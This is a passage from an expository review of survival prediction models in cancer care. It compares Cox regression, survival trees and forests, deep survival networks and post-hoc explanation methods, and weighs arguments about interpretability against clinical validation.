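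A more specific worry is that interpretable models may miss interactions between features. Hormonal treatment, for example, helps women whose breast tumours have oestrogen receptors and does little for the others, but a purely additive model has to give treatment the same effect in both groups. A tree can represent the difference by splitting on receptors first and treatment second, but a sparse tree has few splits, and each one used on an interaction is unavailable for age or tumour size. Additive models can include curves for pairs of features, but a thousand features make about 500,000 pairs, so the software has to screen them. DyS considers a pair only if both features have proved useful on their own, so it will miss two features that matter only in combination.

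It is unclear how often this is a problem in oncology. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) examined a random survival forest that used 76 mostly genetic features to predict survival in breast cancer. None of the 2,850 possible pairs of features ranked among the 76 most important terms, which supports an additive Cox model for those data. In a dataset of patients with HIV, the same method found a strong interaction between general fitness and the count of a type of immune cell. The breast cancer evidence is indirect, because the method cannot reveal an interaction that the forest failed to learn. It also seems at odds with the 14 interactions that Yan and colleagues' method recommended for the German trial, though different features, different thresholds or noise could explain the discrepancy.

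Nearly all the favourable scores come from the people who built the models, which is the strongest objection to this view. Rudin describes how researchers working on complex methods filled their papers with tiny gains that came partly from extra runs or more favourable preprocessing for their own method. Developers of interpretable models face the same temptation. When Zhang and colleagues compared their tree with an additive survival model, the additive software had no settings to tune and failed to give a test result on two of the five datasets. On the maintenance data it scored −5.89, on a scale where ignoring every feature gives 0. This suggests that the software was unsuited to the data or misapplied, so the score is not evidence about additive models in general. They also tried several deep survival networks but could not get the software to run, so their comparison includes none. In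 their preprint, Yan and colleagues call their plain Cox model deliberately naive and concede that a penalised one, which shrinks unhelpful weights, would have been harder to beat.

Claims of equal accuracy need more care than claims of superiority, because a researcher can support them by failing to find a difference. A small test set or a poorly tuned black box makes that more likely. The papers introducing DyS, DNAMite and ADHAM all claim that their models match competing ones. These claims may well be right, but comparisons by researchers with no model to promote, such as Burk and colleagues, are a better test.

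## The view that flexible models earn their opacity

The case for flexible models begins with evidence that risk often doesn't follow a straight line. In *Random Survival Forests*, Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2008) studied 15,586 patients who had heart bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic. Predicted five-year survival rose with body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, up to a value of about 25 and then fell. This pattern was much weaker in patients with healthy kidneys, so the researchers suspected that kidney disease, rather than low weight itself, explained the poor survival of thin patients.

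A plain Cox model gives body mass a single weight, so it cannot represent the curve in its effect or how that curve depends on kidney function. An analyst can add both to the model, but must first suspect them or search for them. The bypass data had 36 variables, which form 630 pairs and 7,140 triples, and Ishwaran and colleagues call checking every combination "brute force". Effects can also change over time, and scans and tissue slides do not come as a short list of features.

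Supporters of flexible models therefore want the software to learn such patterns from the data, and they accept a model that nobody can read in return for better predictions. Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019), in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, suggest that survival analysis has concentrated on interpretability, possibly sacrificing some accuracy.

### Two features that matter only together

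An invented example shows how badly a plain Cox model can fail. Suppose a mutation makes a tumour aggressive, and a drug cancels the mutation's effect but is toxic to patients without it. Patients are split equally into four groups by mutation status and treatment, and within each group, all patients survive for the same time.

| Mutation (x₁) | Drug (x₂) | Survival (months) | Score, plain Cox model | Score with a product term |
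|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | b₁ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | b₂ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 48 | b₁ + b₂ | 0 |

Neither feature is informative alone. Average survival is 30 months with or without the mutation, and 30 months with or without the drug.

A good model gives the two short-lived groups higher scores than the two long-lived ones. To rank patients with only the mutation above patients with neither feature, b₁ must be positive. To rank patients with only the drug above patients with both, b₂ must be larger than b₁ + b₂, so b₁ must be negative. Whatever value b₁ takes, the model gets one of these comparisons right and the other wrong, or ties on both. The same holds for b₂ in the other two comparisons. The C-index is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing, for every pair of weights. Using curves instead of straight lines doesn't help, because a feature with two values has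 only two points on its curve.

A tree that splits on the mutation and then on the drug puts each group in its own leaf and ranks the groups perfectly. A Cox model can produce the same ranking with one extra term, b₃x₁x₂, which equals b₃ for patients with the mutation who receive the drug and zero for everyone else. Setting b₁ and b₂ to 1 and b₃ to −2 gives the scores in the last column. A doctor can still see from this model that the mutation raises the risk of untreated patients and lowers the risk of treated ones.

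The example therefore shows a limit of models that only add up separate effects, and of analysts who stop there, but not of interpretable models in general. The main advantage of a flexible method is that it searches for the missing interaction term. An oncologist would think to test for an interaction between a drug and the mutation it targets, but nobody would think to test one particular pair among 5,000 genes.

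The search can also fail. A program that grows a tree from the top down starts with the split that best separates long survivors from short ones, but here neither the mutation nor the drug separates them on its own. Both therefore score no better than an irrelevant feature, although once the program has split on one of them by luck, the value of the other is obvious. The exhaustive search that Zhang and colleagues developed avoids this problem by comparing whole trees.

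### Averaging a thousand trees

A random survival forest makes such lucky splits more likely by growing many different trees. Ishwaran and colleagues build it as follows.

1. Draw patients at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear several times in the sample, and about 37 percent don't appear at all.
2. Grow a tree on this sample. At each branching point, pick a few features at random and, using only those, find the feature and cut-off that best separate the survival of the two resulting groups.
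3. Continue until any further split would leave a leaf with fewer than a set number of deaths.
4. In each leaf, add up the share of patients at risk who died at each time of death. This gives the cumulative hazard.
5. Repeat for, say, 1,000 trees. To predict for a new patient, find the leaf the patient reaches in each tree and average the cumulative hazards.

The second step usually measures separation with the log-rank statistic, which compares the deaths in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. To illustrate the fourth step, suppose patients A to E from the first section shared a leaf. Deaths occurred when five, four and two patients were at risk, so the cumulative hazard at 24 months is 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.95.

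The random choices make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel in the average. Averaging also smooths the predictions, because two patients of slightly different ages will share a leaf in some of the 1,000 trees and not in others. According to *ggRandomForests* (2016), a software guide, averaging lets forests approximate complex survival functions, including those with non-proportional hazards, and forests have a proven approximation property that single survival trees lack. The drawback is that a person can follow a patient down any one tree but cannot take in all 1,000.

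Each patient is missing from the samples used to grow about 370 of the 1,000 trees. Averaging only those trees gives a prediction that did not use the patient's outcome, so researchers can estimate the forest's error without setting aside patients for testing.

Ishwaran and colleagues compared forests with Cox regression on 11 datasets, four of them versions of the same breast cancer data. Forests that used log-rank splitting had the lowest error, measured by the C-index, in nearly every case. When they added 10, 50 and then 100 columns of random numbers to the breast cancer data, the forests remained stable while the Cox model deteriorated steadily. The comparison did not include a penalised Cox model, so this second result favours forests only over an unpenalised one.

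### A network in place of the weighted sum

In 1995, Faraggi and Simon replaced the weighted sum in the Cox model with a small neural network. Later studies found that it generally predicted no better than the ordinary Cox model. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, revived the idea with newer training techniques. Their model is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(g(x))

where g(x) is a single number that the network computes from all the patient's features. If g(x) is b·x, this is the Cox model again. Because g can be almost any function, the network can represent bends and interactions that nobody specified. The hazards are still proportional, however, so two patients' survival curves still cannot cross.

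The network trains on the partial likelihood, the same quantity that Cox regression uses. At each death, the partial likelihood asks how probable it was, given the scores, that this patient died rather than any of the others then at risk. The baseline hazard cancels out of that probability, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The loss to minimise is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp(g(xⱼ))] + λ‖θ‖²

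The outer sum runs over the N patients who died, and the inner sum over everyone still at risk when patient i died, including i. The last term penalises large network weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The risk scores of patients A to E show how the loss works. A died first with a score of 5, and the model gave A a 64 percent chance of being the first to die, which contributes −log 0.64, or 0.45. B died next, but the model gave B only a 9 percent chance of this because B's score of 2 was below those of C and D. B's death therefore contributes 2.44. D died when only E was also still at risk, which contributes 0.05. The average is 0.98, most of it due to B, so training would mainly raise B's score relative to those of C and D. C was censored and so has no term, but counts among the patients at risk when A and B died.

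Katzman and colleagues first tested DeepSurv on simulated patients. When the true risk was a weighted sum of two features, DeepSurv and the Cox model both had a C-index of 0.78. When risk was highest for patients with middling values of both features, the Cox model scored 0.487 and DeepSurv 0.652. The researchers expected the Cox model to fail only "without adding quadratic terms", meaning squares of the features. As in the mutation example, a readable model could represent the pattern if someone specified it.

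The gains on real breast cancer data were smaller. On METABRIC, a collection of about 1,980 patients with clinical and genetic data, DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.654, against 0.632 for the Cox model and 0.620 for a random survival forest. When the models were trained on patients from Rotterdam and tested on 686 women in a German trial, DeepSurv scored 0.676, the Cox model 0.659 and the forest 0.648. Despite DeepSurv's name, its tuned networks had a single hidden layer for both datasets, with 41 units for one and 8 for the other.

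DeepSurv's published uncertainty range on METABRIC, 0.650 to 0.659, is implausibly narrow for a test set of about 400 patients, since the Scottish falls study had a wider range with about 49,000. The largest gains over the Cox model on real data came from a heart attack study, where the Cox model scored 0.816, DeepSurv 0.867 and the forest 0.893. Kvamme and colleagues later pointed out that this version of the data contains several copies of some patients' records. If copies of one patient's record are in both the training and test data, a flexible model can do well by memorizing that patient.

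Katzman and colleagues also used DeepSurv to recommend treatments. In the German trial, median survival was 40.1 months for women whose actual treatment matched the recommendation and 31.8 months for the others. The researchers left a plain Cox model out of this comparison because it recommends the same treatment to everyone, so including it would amount to comparing the treated group with the control group. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the eight-month difference came from tailoring treatment to each woman and how much from the treatment's average benefit.

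### A probability for each month

Lee, Zame and colleagues dropped the Cox formula in *DeepHit*, published the same year. DeepHit divides time into intervals, months in their experiments, and the network outputs a probability of the event for each one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of surviving past a given month is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities through that month. The model has no baseline hazard, and its survival curves can take any shape and cross. With several possible causes of death, the network outputs a probability for each combination of cause and month.

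The training loss has two parts. The first is smaller when the network assigned a higher probability to what was observed. Suppose the network predicts a 10 percent chance that a patient dies in the first interval and a 30 percent chance in the second. If the patient dies in the second, the contribution to the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. If the patient was last seen alive at the end of that interval, the contribution is −log 0.6, or 0.51, because the network predicted a 60 percent chance of surviving that long.

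The second part is a ranking term. For each comparable pair, in which patient i died at time s and patient j lived longer, it adds

exp(−[F(s | xᵢ) − F(s | xⱼ)] / σ)

where F(s | x) is the predicted probability of having died by time s and σ controls how sharply the penalty rises. If σ is 0.1, and the network gives i a 40 percent risk and j a 50 percent risk, the pair is in the wrong order and adds e, or 2.72. With the two risks swapped, it adds only 0.37. A coefficient α sets how much the ranking term matters.

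Lee and colleagues scored the models with Antolini's version of the C-index, which counts almost exactly what DeepHit's ranking term rewards. On METABRIC, using 21 clinical features, DeepHit scored 0.691 and the Cox model 0.648. Without the ranking term, DeepHit fell to 0.646, so the network's flexibility brought no gain by itself on those data. For deaths from breast cancer among 68,325 patients in SEER, an American cancer registry, DeepHit scored 0.752 and the Cox model 0.639. There, DeepHit kept most of its lead without the ranking term, scoring 0.736. Lee and colleagues attribute this large lead to curved or time-varying effects, but they did not test that explanation by giving the Cox model curves or interactions.

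Training a model to rank patients can make its predicted survival probabilities less accurate. When Kvamme and colleagues tested DeepHit on four datasets, it had the highest C-index on two and the worst integrated Brier score on three. They had tuned it for the C-index, which gave more weight to the ranking part of its two-part loss.

### Letting effects change over time

Cox-Time, which Kvamme and colleagues introduced, keeps the structure of DeepSurv but gives the network the time as an extra input:

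h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(g(t, x))

A feature can now raise the hazard in the first year and lower it in the fifth. This makes training slower, because every patient's score changes with time, so the software would have to recompute the scores of everyone at risk at each death. Kvamme and colleagues found that it was often enough to compare each patient who died with one randomly chosen patient who was still at risk. The loss becomes the average over deaths of

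log(1 + exp[g(Tᵢ, xⱼ) − g(Tᵢ, xᵢ)])

where i died at time Tᵢ and j is the patient chosen for comparison. A network that gives everyone the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and useful learning brings it below that.

Kvamme and colleagues note that classical survival analysis does something similar with terms such as x·t, a feature multiplied by time. Suppose the weight on a treatment is −0.7 + 0.35t, with t in years. The treatment then halves the hazard at the start, has no effect at two years and doubles the hazard at four. A Cox model with that term could represent the kind of reversal that the plain Cox model missed in Langbein and colleagues' simulation, and a doctor could read it. But the analyst has to choose which features get such a term and how their effects change over time, whereas Cox-Time learns both.

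The results below are from their experiments on METABRIC, the combined Rotterdam and German data, and subscriptions to KKBox, a music streaming service, where the event was a customer leaving. They used Antolini's C-index (higher is better) and the integrated Brier score (IBS; lower is better).

| Model | METABRIC: C-index | IBS | Rotterdam and German: C-index | IBS | KKBox: C-index | IBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
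| Linear Cox | 0.628 | 0.183 | 0.666 | 0.180 | 0.816 | 0.127 |
| DeepSurv (their version) | 0.636 | 0.176 | 0.674 | 0.170 | 0.841 | 0.111 |
| Cox-Time | 0.662 | 0.172 | 0.677 | 0.169 | 0.861 | 0.107 |
| DeepHit | 0.675 | 0.184 | 0.670 | 0.178 | 0.888 | 0.147 |
| Random survival forest | 0.652 | 0.176 | 0.669 | 0.171 | 0.870 | 0.111 |

DeepSurv's C-index lead over the Cox model on METABRIC shrank from 0.023 in the original DeepSurv paper to 0.008 in this comparison. Cox-Time had the best Brier score on all three datasets and improved on the Cox model's C-index by 0.034 on METABRIC, 0.011 on the combined breast cancer data and 0.045 on KKBox. The Cox model included no nonlinear terms, interactions or time-varying effects, and adding them might have closed part of the gap.

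### Images

Nobody can add the missing terms by hand when the input is an image. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers, and a weight on any one of them would be meaningless because moving the slide slightly would put different tissue at the same pixel. A convolutional network instead passes small filters across the whole picture to detect a pattern wherever it occurs, then condenses the results into a few numbers.

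The rest of the model need not be opaque. Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis*, a review of 61 methods, describe models that add a network's output to an ordinary weighted sum:

h(t | x, z) = h₀(t) exp(b·x + γd(z))

Here x is the list of clinical features, z is the image, d(z) is the number the network computes from the image, and γ is the weight on that number. A doctor can read the weights on age and stage as in any Cox model, and only the contribution of the image stays hidden.

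### The trade-off as a premise

Some researchers now assume that interpretable models are less accurate. Erbil, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Variational Contrastive Learning for Joint Risk Stratification and Time-to-Event Estimation*, write that deep learning in survival analysis "faces a fundamental trade-off between performance and interpretability". They propose a network that sorts patients into risk groups, which they regard as interpretable, and aim to match the accuracy of networks that only predict.

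They cite the review by Wiegrebe and colleagues as evidence of deep learning's predictive power, but it offers little support for a general claim. Wiegrebe and colleagues say that machine-learning methods often predict better than traditional statistical models, but also conclude that nobody can directly compare the scores published for the 61 methods, because researchers prepared the data differently, used different versions of the C-index and had many chances to favour their own method. The code for 25 of the methods is not public.

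Erbil and colleagues' own experiments don't test the trade-off either, because they compare only black-box models and include neither a Cox model nor a random survival forest. They compare DeepSurv and DeepHit with neural networks that form patient groups. On three of the four datasets, the best existing grouping network either beat both DeepSurv and DeepHit or came within 0.001 of the better one. On the fourth, a breast cancer dataset, DeepSurv led by 0.018, but its score typically varied by 0.047 between random splits of the data. The grouping networks are not interpretable in the sense used here. A reader can see which group a patient belongs to, but a neural network assigns the group, and the researchers had to train a separate random forest to find which features distinguished the groups.

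### What the view predicts

If flexible models do better because they find patterns that nobody specified in advance, their lead should grow with the number of patients, and especially with the number of deaths, because it takes many deaths to tell a real interaction from noise. Wiegrebe and colleagues expect the same, noting that deep networks are usually less able to beat simpler models on smaller datasets.

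The early results fit this only in part. In the SEER registry, DeepHit led the Cox model by 0.113 for breast cancer, which caused 10,634 deaths, and by 0.012 for cardiovascular disease, which caused 903. But among 60,400 heart transplant patients, of whom 29,436 died, its lead was only 0.023. In the study of hip fractures in 3.5 million Swedes, Cox models did about as well as a neural network, which also counts against a simple link with size. But these datasets differ in much more than size. A cleaner test would be to train both kinds of model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 patients from the same registry and check whether the gap widens. Pretraining on other data could weaken the link, as it already does for images. Developers of tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many other tables, hope it will do the same for clinical records.

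The lead should also be larger where interactions are strong, and it should shrink when an analyst adds the right terms to the Cox model. If a forest beats a plain Cox model by 0.03 but beats one with nonlinear terms and a few interactions by only 0.005, most of its lead came from the plain model's poor specification. If the lead stays at 0.03, the forest has captured a pattern that the analyst could not easily write down.

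Finally, flexible models should have a larger advantage on raw inputs than on measured features. A pathologist who records a tumour's grade reduces the slide to one number. A network that receives the slide itself can look for patterns the pathologist did not record, which it could not recover from the grade alone. A fair test would give the Cox model everything that pathologists can measure on the same slides.

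## The view that opacity can be handled by explanation or by testing

If a boosted model or a neural network predicts survival better than any model doctors can read, some researchers think a hospital can use the black box and attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. Others don't require an explanation, but want tests on patients to prove that the model works, as drugs must be tested. Both groups accept opaque models, but supporters of testing are also among the sharpest critics of explanations.

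### Fitting a Cox model around one patient

Researchers first developed post-hoc explanations for models that output a single number, such as the probability of a disease. A survival model outputs a whole curve, so the methods needed adapting. *SurvLIME* (Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov, 2020) adapts LIME, a popular method that approximates a complex model near one case. It uses a Cox model as the approximation and builds it for one patient as follows.

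1. Estimate a baseline hazard from the training data.
2. Invent about 1,000 patients who each differ slightly from the real one.
3. Run the black box on every invented patient to get a cumulative hazard curve.
4. Give each invented patient a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one. Someone halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood counts 0.29 times as much as the real patient.
5. Find the Cox weights b that bring the Cox model's curves as close as possible to the black box's.

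Apart from a correction for working with logarithms, the last step minimises

Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ [log Hⱼ(xₖ) − log H₀ⱼ − b·xₖ]² Δtⱼ

Here Hⱼ(xₖ) is the black box's cumulative hazard for invented patient k in time interval j, H₀ⱼ is the baseline cumulative hazard, wₖ is the weight given to invented patient k, and Δtⱼ is the length of the interval. The doctor receives the coefficients b. A coefficient of 0.05 for age would mean that, among patients similar to the real one, each extra year multiplies the hazard by about 1.05.

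Kovalev and colleagues first used the method to explain Cox models with known weights, and its estimates closely matched those weights. In one test, they trained a Cox model on combined data from two groups whose survival depended on different features. The explanation matched the model's weights but not the weights used to generate the data. Such an explanation describes the model, including its mistakes, and is not evidence about the disease.

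With a random survival forest, the imitation's survival curves lay close to the forest's, but there were no true weights against which to check the explanation's weights. When the forest was trained on only 10 to 40 patients, the explanation's weights differed for every training set. Kovalev and colleagues attribute this to changes in the forest itself. Langbein and colleagues object that all the simulated data came from Cox models, which favours an imitation that is also a Cox model, and that Kovalev's group never justified its formula for weighting the invented patients.

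### Dividing a prediction among its features

*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) extends SHAP by calculating each feature's contribution to a prediction separately at each time, without using a second model to imitate the first. The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

The calculation starts from the average prediction for all patients, then fills in one patient's features one after another and records how much each changes the prediction. The change depends on which features are already filled in, so the method averages over all possible orders:

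φₜ(d) = average over orders of [eₜ(earlier features and d) − eₜ(earlier features)]

Here eₜ is the average predicted survival at time t when the listed features are fixed at the patient's values and the others vary. An invented example is a 75-year-old woman with four affected lymph nodes and a model that uses only age and number of affected nodes.

| Features filled in | Predicted survival at 1 year | Predicted survival at 5 years |
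|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97% | 80% |
| Age | 94% | 74% |
| Nodes | 96% | 66% |
| Both | 92% | 56% |

At five years, filling in age first lowers the prediction by 6 points, and filling in the nodes then lowers it by 18. In the other order, the nodes lower it by 14 points and age by 10. The averages are −8 for age and −16 for nodes, which add up to the 24-point drop from 80 to 56 percent. At one year, the same calculation gives −3.5 for age and −1.5 for nodes. Age matters more to the one-year prediction and nodes matter more to the five-year prediction, a change that SurvLIME's single weight per feature could not show.

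The number of possible orders grows from two with two features to 362,880 with nine, so the software usually samples the orders or uses a regression-based shortcut. Krzyziński and colleagues warn that the calculation is slow and that the credits may mislead when a model's features interact.

The method was tested on 1,000 simulated patients with a feature that improved survival at first and worsened it later. When it was used to explain a random survival forest, the credit for this feature changed sign over time in 95 percent of patients. The credit never changed sign in a Cox model, which is correct because a plain Cox model cannot represent the reversal. But in the forest, the credit for a column of pure noise also changed sign in 48 percent of patients. Credits for noise stay close to zero, so their sign means little. A doctor looking at one patient's plot would still need to know how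 large a credit has to be before it means anything.

### The Netherlands Cancer Registry study

*Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights* (Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues, 2021) is probably the best-known use of such explanations on a large cancer registry. The study included 36,658 Dutch women who had surgery for non-metastatic breast cancer diagnosed between 2005 and 2008, with death as the event. Selection algorithms and clinicians each picked six features, with three in common, which left nine: age, tumour size, stage, grade, tissue type, receptor status, the number of lymph nodes removed, the number with cancer, and the ratio of the two.

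The researchers compared a Cox model with a random survival forest, a survival support vector machine (a method that learns to rank patients) and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They tuned the machine-learning models by trying 25 random combinations of settings and scored all four models by ten-fold cross-validation. The Cox model, the forest and the support vector machine had C-indices of 0.63 to 0.64, while XGBoost had a C-index of 0.73.

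They then applied ordinary SHAP, which gives each feature one credit, to the Cox model and XGBoost. Age, stage and tumour size mattered most in both, but the two models used them differently. Age began to raise the predicted risk at about 58 in the Cox model and at about 65 in XGBoost. The Cox model's risk rose steadily with tumour size, whereas XGBoost's levelled off after about 45 millimetres. XGBoost also had an interaction between age and stage, in which a higher stage raised the risk considerably for women under 60 but much less for older women.

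Moncada-Torres and colleagues conclude that these curves and interactions explain at least part of XGBoost's lead. SHAP shows that XGBoost contains them, but not how much they add to the C-index. The forest's score is a problem for this account, because a forest can also represent curves and interactions, yet it ranked patients no better than the Cox model.

The Cox model's score also looks too low for its weights. Its hazard ratio for age is 1.055 per year, and the women's ages had a standard deviation of 14 years. If hazards are proportional and the ages roughly follow a bell curve, age alone should put about 68 percent of pairs in the right order, but the model's score with all nine features is only 63 percent. XGBoost came from a different software package than the three low-scoring models. Sierra and colleagues found that packages can compute the C-index differently, so some of XGBoost's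 lead may be due to software. The Dutch researchers ask for confirmation in other large datasets.

They also considered adding curves and interactions to the Cox model, but decided this would take too much work and probably overfit. With 36,658 patients, a few extra terms would carry little risk of overfitting. The SHAP plots suggest which terms to try: a bend in the effect of age near 65, a plateau for tumour size, and an interaction between age and stage. Yan and colleagues later used SHAP this way to redesign a Cox model for falls. Doing the same with the Dutch data would have shown how much of XGBoost's lead a readable model could recover.

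### How explanations can mislead

Correlated features cause problems for most explanation methods. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated features, one strongly protective and the other strongly harmful, and trained a random survival forest. They drew partial dependence plots, which set one feature to a series of values for every patient and average the resulting predictions. The plots showed only a weak effect for each feature. They included predictions for combinations of high values of one feature with low values of the other, which were unreliable because hardly any patients in the data had such combinations. Another type of plot, which compares predictions only over small steps near real patients, showed both strong effects.

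The ratio of affected to removed lymph nodes in the Dutch data is an extreme case, because it cannot change while both counts stay fixed. A method that fills in some features and draws the others from different patients can produce a woman with ten affected nodes out of three removed. Stage also depends partly on tumour size and nodes, so these features share information. Dividing the credit among them can make each look less important than the information they share.

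Different methods can also give different explanations of the same model. Krzyziński and colleagues applied both SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t) to a Cox model, using records of 299 patients with heart failure. Blood sodium most often ranked as the most important feature with SurvLIME, and age most often ranked first with SurvSHAP(t). As a check, the researchers shuffled each of the eight features in turn and measured how much the predictions worsened; by this measure, sodium ranked third from last.

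SurvSHAP(t)'s developers compared it with SurvLIME in simulations where they knew how a Cox model's features should rank. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with that ranking, SurvLIME scored 0.76 on one dataset and 0.45 on another, while SurvSHAP(t) scored 0.92 and 0.75. Even their own method did not fully recover the order in a model whose weights can be read directly. Part of the disagreement arises because the rankings define importance differently. The reference ranking multiplied each weight by the patient's value for that feature, while a Shapley value measures how much the feature moves the prediction away from the average. For a patient of average age, the product for age can be large even though its Shapley value is close to zero.

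An imitation can also be wrong about how the model treats patients similar to the one in question. Suppose a forest gives every patient between 58 and 62 the same hazard, twice the baseline. SurvLIME's baseline is fixed, so it has to reproduce the doubled hazard through its weights. If age is the only feature, the best weight for a patient of 60 is about log 2 / 60, or 0.012 per year. A doctor would conclude that ten more years raise the hazard by 12 percent, although age makes no difference to the forest's predictions around 60. *SurvBeX* (2023), from SurvLIME's developers, also notes that hazards may not be proportional even in a small neighbourhood, and replaces the Cox model with a more flexible estimator.

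More flexible imitations face Rudin's dilemma. If an imitation were faithful to the black box, the hospital could use the imitation instead. Langbein and colleagues raise the same issue about SurvNAM, which imitates a black box with an additive model. The dilemma applies mainly to imitations of a whole model. A Cox model that is accurate only for patients similar to a given patient cannot replace the black box for everyone else, and Shapley values are not a model.

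*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations only approximate a model but argues that they can still be useful. An approximate explanation may help doctors anticipate how a model behaves, justify their decisions and make more accurate judgements when working with it. Experiments can measure whether doctors do become more accurate.

### Proof of performance instead of understanding

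The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand understanding. Doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Two of London's examples come from breast cancer. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence, until a series of trials proved them wrong. A mistaken theory of how drugs act also led doctors to give women with end-stage disease high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. London adds that a clinician's judgement is itself opaque, whereas anyone can measure and improve a program's accuracy. London calls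 a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate model for its simplicity exposes patients to more errors.

London also reads the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted risk under standard treatment, which usually meant intensive care for patients with asthma. It would have been wrong only if used to decide who needed that care. London proposes testing a model for one specific decision and restricting it to that decision, much as drugs are approved for specific uses. Being able to read the model could even make misuse more likely, because doctors might mistake its associations for causes.

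London wants developers to validate a model on data from varied settings, look for conditions in which it fails, compare it with standard care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes patients care about, and keep auditing it afterwards. A cross-validated C-index, like the 0.73 in the Dutch study, falls far short of this. The argument also depends on the black box being more accurate, because London gives no reason to prefer it over a readable model that predicts equally well.

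Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also put validation first, but they criticise explanations more directly. They accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but argue that explanations fail for individual patients, because a doctor usually cannot tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sound and falls back on intuition. They want developers to validate models rigorously in as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not worse off.

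Much of the evidence for this criticism comes from medical images. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heat maps, which mark the areas of an X-ray that most affected a model's output, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. Even when a heat map highlights the right area, such as a kidney, the doctor still does not know whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in the same spot.

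*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) uses the kidney example to limit the criticism. Unlike a pixel, a blood glucose level means something by itself. If an explanation attributes a poor prognosis to four affected lymph nodes, an oncologist can judge whether that reason is sensible. Most clinical survival models use features of this kind, so evidence from heat maps does not apply directly to them.

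### What testing can miss

Cinà and colleagues argue that trials leave gaps, though they do not want explanations to replace them. Trials often enrol patients who are unlike those in ordinary clinics, they take a long time, and their results can quickly go out of date. A model may also become unreliable when its inputs change. Unlike a drug, whose molecules are the same in every hospital, a survival model depends on how each laboratory measures receptors and how each pathologist grades tumours.

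They therefore reject the comparison with drugs. They think a closer one is the X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because someone has to watch for the ways it can fail. They also doubt that ignorance about some drugs is a standard worth copying. Explanations can also help before a trial. If they show developers that a model relies on something clinically implausible, the developers can discard the model instead of testing it on patients.

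Trials cannot cover every hospital and every later change in treatment, but explanations would not necessarily reveal the problems that trials miss. Anyone could read version 2.2 of PREDICT, but its terms did not show that it had gone out of date. Researchers discovered this by comparing its predictions with outcomes in newer patients. Reading a model helps with other kinds of faults, such as the asthma term. A hospital that relies on only one of these checks will miss some faults that it could have found with the other.

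Leaving aside any legal duty to explain, the case for requiring explanations seems to depend on what a model is allowed to do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. That leaves room for an opaque survival model whose output an oncologist weighs against other evidence, though the oncologist is a safeguard only if they can notice when the model is wrong.

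### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish each clinician's baseline (HealthDay News, 2023). For the cases with AI, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone (The Hospitalist). Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

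Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have warned clinicians of the bias.

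This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence about cancer prognosis, because the clinicians were diagnosing lung and heart disease from written cases, and the explanations marked areas of images instead of naming features such as age or stage. The 4.4-point gain is also the difference between using AI with explanations and using no AI, so it does not measure what the explanations added.

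*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions. Adding the heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons all went through the three stages in the same order, a second look at the scans may account for some of the first gain.

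That was one of only eight studies (15.7 percent) that the review rated as at low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. They rated counterfactuals highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactuals show how an input would have to change to alter the model's output. Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement, because trusting a model that is wrong makes decisions worse.

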